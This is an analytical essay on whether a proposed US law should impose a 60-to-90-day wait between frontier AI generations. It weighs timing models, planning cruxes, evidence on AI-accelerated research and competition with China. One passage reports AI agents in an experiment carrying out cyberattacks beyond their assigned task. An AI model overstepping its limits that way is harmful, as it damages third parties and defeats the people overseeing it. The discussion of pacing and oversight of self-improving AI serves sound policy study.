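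How much future people add to the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how safe the world becomes later. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of a paper by Thorstad, explains that preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow. Humanity can expect to last about five centuries at a constant risk of 20% a century, and a thousand centuries at 0.1%. Someone who cares equally about all future people should therefore put far more into surviving AI if they also think an aligned superintelligence would end the other dangers.

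### Objections to Bostrom's timing model

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it counts only people alive today. Häggström makes this objection in *Full speed ahead* and calls the push to speed up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, argued that even existing people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He thinks the paper's moral view may be part of a more plausible view, but he doesn't endorse it as a complete one.

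The commenter habryka thought this moral premise settled the answer before the modelling began. He argued that almost any politician would consider human extinction a catastrophe, even if everyone alive got to finish a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on present citizens than on the distant future.

Both points seem right, and neither view describes most people well. Most people would probably accept something closer to the commenter's 10% sacrifice, which is enough to lengthen the delay from months to more than a decade.

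Some objections to the arithmetic are weaker. Assuming a life of a million years instead of 1,400 only raises the threshold in the basic model from 18.6% to 19.2%, whereas one commenter thought it would favour an immediate launch in almost every case. Another worried that each new generation would rerun the model and postpone the launch again. That wouldn't happen if research keeps making progress, because the threshold stays the same while the risk falls towards it.

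A more serious gap is that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He does model what would happen if death rates fell, and he agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait. If people could expect 80 more years instead of 40, the threshold in the basic model would fall from 19% to 10%, and the delay from a 50% risk would grow from nine years to 15.

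Death is also the worst outcome in the model. Several commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in servitude or torment them indefinitely. For anyone who thinks such outcomes are likely, the best waiting time is longer than the tables suggest, as long as waiting makes those outcomes less likely.

Finally, nobody can simply choose the date. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into less careful countries or secret military projects, and says his results don't by themselves support any policy. One critic replied that several of these describe a failed pause, and that a properly enforced one would avoid them. A campaigner still has to consider how likely failure is. Suppose a badly enforced pause made risk fall by 2% a year instead of 10%. If the risk started at 50%, waiting would no longer benefit the average person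 alive today, because Bostrom's threshold would rise to 54%. Waiting would still improve humanity's chance of survival, because Binder's threshold would rise only to about 5%.

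## One decision of 2026 put through each model

Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, but a law could set a minimum interval between generations of AI. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the US Congress for such a law. It would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The new Congress convenes in January, so its members may soon have to decide whether to support it.

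### What the wait would do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without people, that successor builds the next, and so on. AI can't yet do this alone, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

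The wait is one of five principles. The others are risk assessments before training or internal use, tests that can lead the government to block a model, outside evaluators embedded in each company, and safety standards that rise with capability. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

During the wait, a developer could presumably keep using its previous model for research. If the new model would make research $g$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $W$ days costs

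$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days of progress. A 90-day wait costs 15 days if the new model would speed up research by a fifth, and 45 days if it would double the speed. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest, as a control rod should.

Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable, although safety and security staff can use it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

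The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when they should stop. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks.

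Six of the waits proposed for the law would add at most 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). But if each new model sped up research by only a fifth, six 90-day waits would add three months.

### Supporters and critics

Many people in the industry support slowing down in some form. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called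 for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global pact to keep humans in control. These statements support pacing in general, so they don't show that the other companies would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that big developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance but the many firms adapting small models can't.

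This objection is stronger against audits and resident evaluators than against the wait. The developer with the best new model loses the most from the wait. Firms that adapt small models would be exempt if the rules apply only near the frontier. Still, much depends on how the law defines "near" and "much stronger", and the leading companies will have the most expertise to offer when Congress writes those definitions.

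Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints a September post in which Sacks had made another argument, telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic's 14 days show that they can, up to a point. But Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. A law would make its American competitors wait too. Amodei also thinks some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without the government's support.

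Other critics doubt the people who would enforce the rules. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

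### The decision in eight models

Pace's premises favour giving alignment researchers more time, especially if AGI may come soon. The crux is what makes alignment hard. A few months per model would hardly matter if alignment needs decades of new theory, but the wait would help if researchers have to study each new system closely and fix what they find. Amodei holds the second view, since he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

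A planner who works in layers would place the wait under an intermediate goal such as "safety work keeps up with capabilities". The doubtful link is compliance, because safety research is exempt from Anthropic's own wait, and a project to make a model more reliable can also make it more capable. Under a similar law, a company could technically comply by relabelling its projects as safety research, unless inspectors could tell the difference. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the evaluators already working inside the companies aren't getting the full access the companies promised.

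A planner using theories of victory would ask which endgame the wait would help bring about. The wait fits Cooperative Development well, and a government could later extend it into a moratorium. A supporter of Strategic Advantage would ask whether the United States could wait and still stay ahead. Amodei's plan combines parts of both, with limits at home and tighter controls on what China can buy. The crux is therefore whether foreign rivals would accept limits or could be held back without their consent.

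On MTAIR's map, the wait would affect the path from self-improvement through a very fast takeoff to catastrophe. If automated research would make AI improve suddenly, the wait could preserve the last period in which people can correct mistakes. If progress would stay gradual without the wait, people could correct most mistakes as they appeared, and waiting would add little.

Carlsmith's product allows a rough comparison of the benefit with the harm. Suppose the wait lowered his probability for the alignment premise from 40% to 38%. On his 2021 figures, the total risk would fall by about 0.26 percentage points. But if careless companies gained ground while careful ones waited, high-impact failures would become more likely, and a rise in that premise's probability from 65% to just over 68% would cancel the benefit. Whether waiting reduces risk overall depends on which of the two probabilities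 changes by the larger proportion, whatever the total risk.

Most questions in the forecasting studies were about events in 2030 or later, which is too late for a vote in 2027. Anthropic's 14-day experiment could provide useful information much sooner. Waiting probably removes some risk if the company's safety staff find faults in a new model during the wait and change the next model's training as a result, but probably not if they find only what they would have found anyway. Anthropic has an interest in the result, so outsiders should count what the staff find. A legislator who would vote the same way regardless of the result has no reason to wait for it.

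A robust planner would look for a version of the law that does reasonably well whether or not self-improvement takes off. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend that the United States take low-regret steps now in case it later needs to slow automated AI research. One such step could be a law that lets an agency impose the wait once it sees certain signs. This would do little harm if the danger proved overblown. It would fail if the signs came too late or were known only inside the companies, so the crux is whether officials would see them in time.

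The timing models compare the risk that research removes during the wait with what people lose by waiting. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 10% and the wait delays superintelligence by the full 90 days. On Bostrom's basic assumptions, an average person alive today benefits only if the extra research removes more than about 5% of that risk, bringing it below about 9.5%. If the goal is humanity's survival, removing about 0.2% of the risk is enough on Binder's example figures. Two people who agree about how much risk the research would remove can therefore disagree about the law if only one of them counts future generations.

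| Kind of model | Crux it picks out | The wait looks better if |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit premises | What makes alignment hard | Researchers mainly need time with each new system |
| Layered goals | Compliance | Inspectors can tell safety research from capability research |
| Theories of victory | Rivals abroad | They accept limits, or export controls hold them back |
| Hypothesis map | Takeoff speed | Automated research would make AI improve suddenly |
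| Probability product | Safer models against more careless developers | Alignment improves by more than careless development grows, in proportion |
| Value of information | What safety staff learn during a wait | They find faults that change how they train the next model |
| Robust planning | Early warning | Officials wouldn't see the danger in time to impose a wait later |
| Timing | Safety progress during the wait, and whose future counts | Research removes risk quickly, or future people count |

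### A threshold for the wait

Several of these cruxes come down to one comparison. Suppose waiting removes $a$ percentage points of risk because researchers make the next model safer. With probability $q$, it also lets a less careful rival catch up who otherwise wouldn't have, which adds $b$ points. On average, waiting lowers the risk by

$$a-qb$$

points, so it is worthwhile as long as $q$ is below $a/b$. To take purely illustrative numbers, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 5, the threshold is 0.2. Waiting removes half a point on average if $q$ is 0.1 and adds half a point if $q$ is 0.3.

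Someone can therefore reasonably oppose the wait on its own and support it as part of a package. If export controls lowered $q$ from 0.3 to 0.1, they would turn a harmful law into a useful one. Amodei proposes such a combination. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, and also wants to stop China from using American data centres remotely or stealing models.

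The threshold also shows how much the answer about rivals is worth. A legislator who thinks $q$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 is exactly at the threshold. If they learned the true value before voting, they would support the wait only if $q$ were 0.1, and would remove 0.25 points on average.

The calculation covers a single wait, but the law would require one for every much stronger model. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is usually no more than 6 to 12 months. If each wait shortened the lead by the full 60 to 90 days and China never waited, the lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. If each wait shortened it by only 15 days, a six-month lead would last for 12 generations. A wait that passes the test this year may fail it in 2028, so there's a good case for requiring Congress to review the law regularly.

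### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, at least on well-defined tasks. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but is very unsure of that number. It is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation.

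*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), some employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

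OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25% of attempts to write the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. On OpenAI's version of an AI capability index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster, far from double, than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that more code and experiments don't by themselves show faster scientific progress.

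Choosing what to try next is a harder skill, and OpenAI's staff still think they are better at it than AI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study, adds that researchers who work on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developed some solutions together with the company's coding agent. One of them credited the agent with important ideas. A pretraining researcher also said people were better judges of which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. These are opinions, so they are fairly weak evidence about how soon AI could direct its own research.

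AI is clearly speeding up research at the leading developers, but the evidence that it could soon run the whole process alone is much weaker. This supports having a law ready more than it supports imposing long waits today. Anthropic's pace doubled in about a year, during which it trained several models, so each model probably added much less than a doubling. At present, a 90-day wait might set the company back only a few weeks. That would be a small burden, but it also means the wait is unlikely to slow AI down much yet.

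But the delay could grow quickly. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision.

### Whether alignment training carries over

If alignment training works only in situations like the ones developers train for, a model that passes its tests could still behave badly when it helps design its successor. An incident this year shows why people worry about this.

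In an experiment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, AI agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. The Indian Express reports that this was one of two developments that hardened Amodei's views. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents don't always stay within the limits people intend, but it doesn't show how often that happens or whether more time would have prevented it.

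VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think it is no longer safe to release their companies' strongest internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees know about models that outsiders can't examine, but they may be as worried about misuse as about alignment. Anthropic, for example, intends its pause on general releases to last until it gets better at detecting misuse.

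The incident and the employees' worries moderately favour giving people time to study a model before it helps build another. Neither shows how much risk 90 days of such work would remove, which the timing models need as an input. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, but thezvi objects that he doesn't explain why, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. If alignment training carries over poorly because of deep problems that take years to solve, short waits won't be enough, and Häggström's case for stopping is stronger than Amodei's for slowing down.

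### How close the rivals are

If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead, China couldn't overtake American developers during a single wait. This is only moderate evidence for a low $q$ at first, because Amodei wants the law to pass. Sacks, who opposes the plan, also said American companies were ahead in September, when he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly at the frontier.

Export controls are supposed to protect that lead, but The National reports fears that Nvidia's most advanced chips have reached Beijing. If they have, $q$ is higher, though the fears alone are weak evidence.

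Even with enough chips, Chinese developers would find it easier to follow a leader closely than to take the lead. They can train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier far by itself. If that's right, the first few waits carry little risk from China. The larger risk may come from an American company that breaks the rules, since American developers are only months apart. For example, Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap.

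### Whether states can agree

An agreement with China would lower $q$ more reliably than export controls, and there are some early signs of one. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds, but the hotline doesn't require either government to slow down. The global pact that Hassabis backed, proposed by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, rests on the single principle that humans must always control AI. It doesn't specify how long anyone should wait between models.

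These steps are only weak evidence of cooperation. Neither government has committed to slowing self-improvement, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. A waiting period would also be harder to verify than a limit on the size of data centres, because inspectors would have to know what a company's researchers were doing with a model inside its offices. American companies have only begun to let outsiders check that, and China would have to allow it too. When members of Congress estimate $q$ in early 2027, they should assume that China won't wait.
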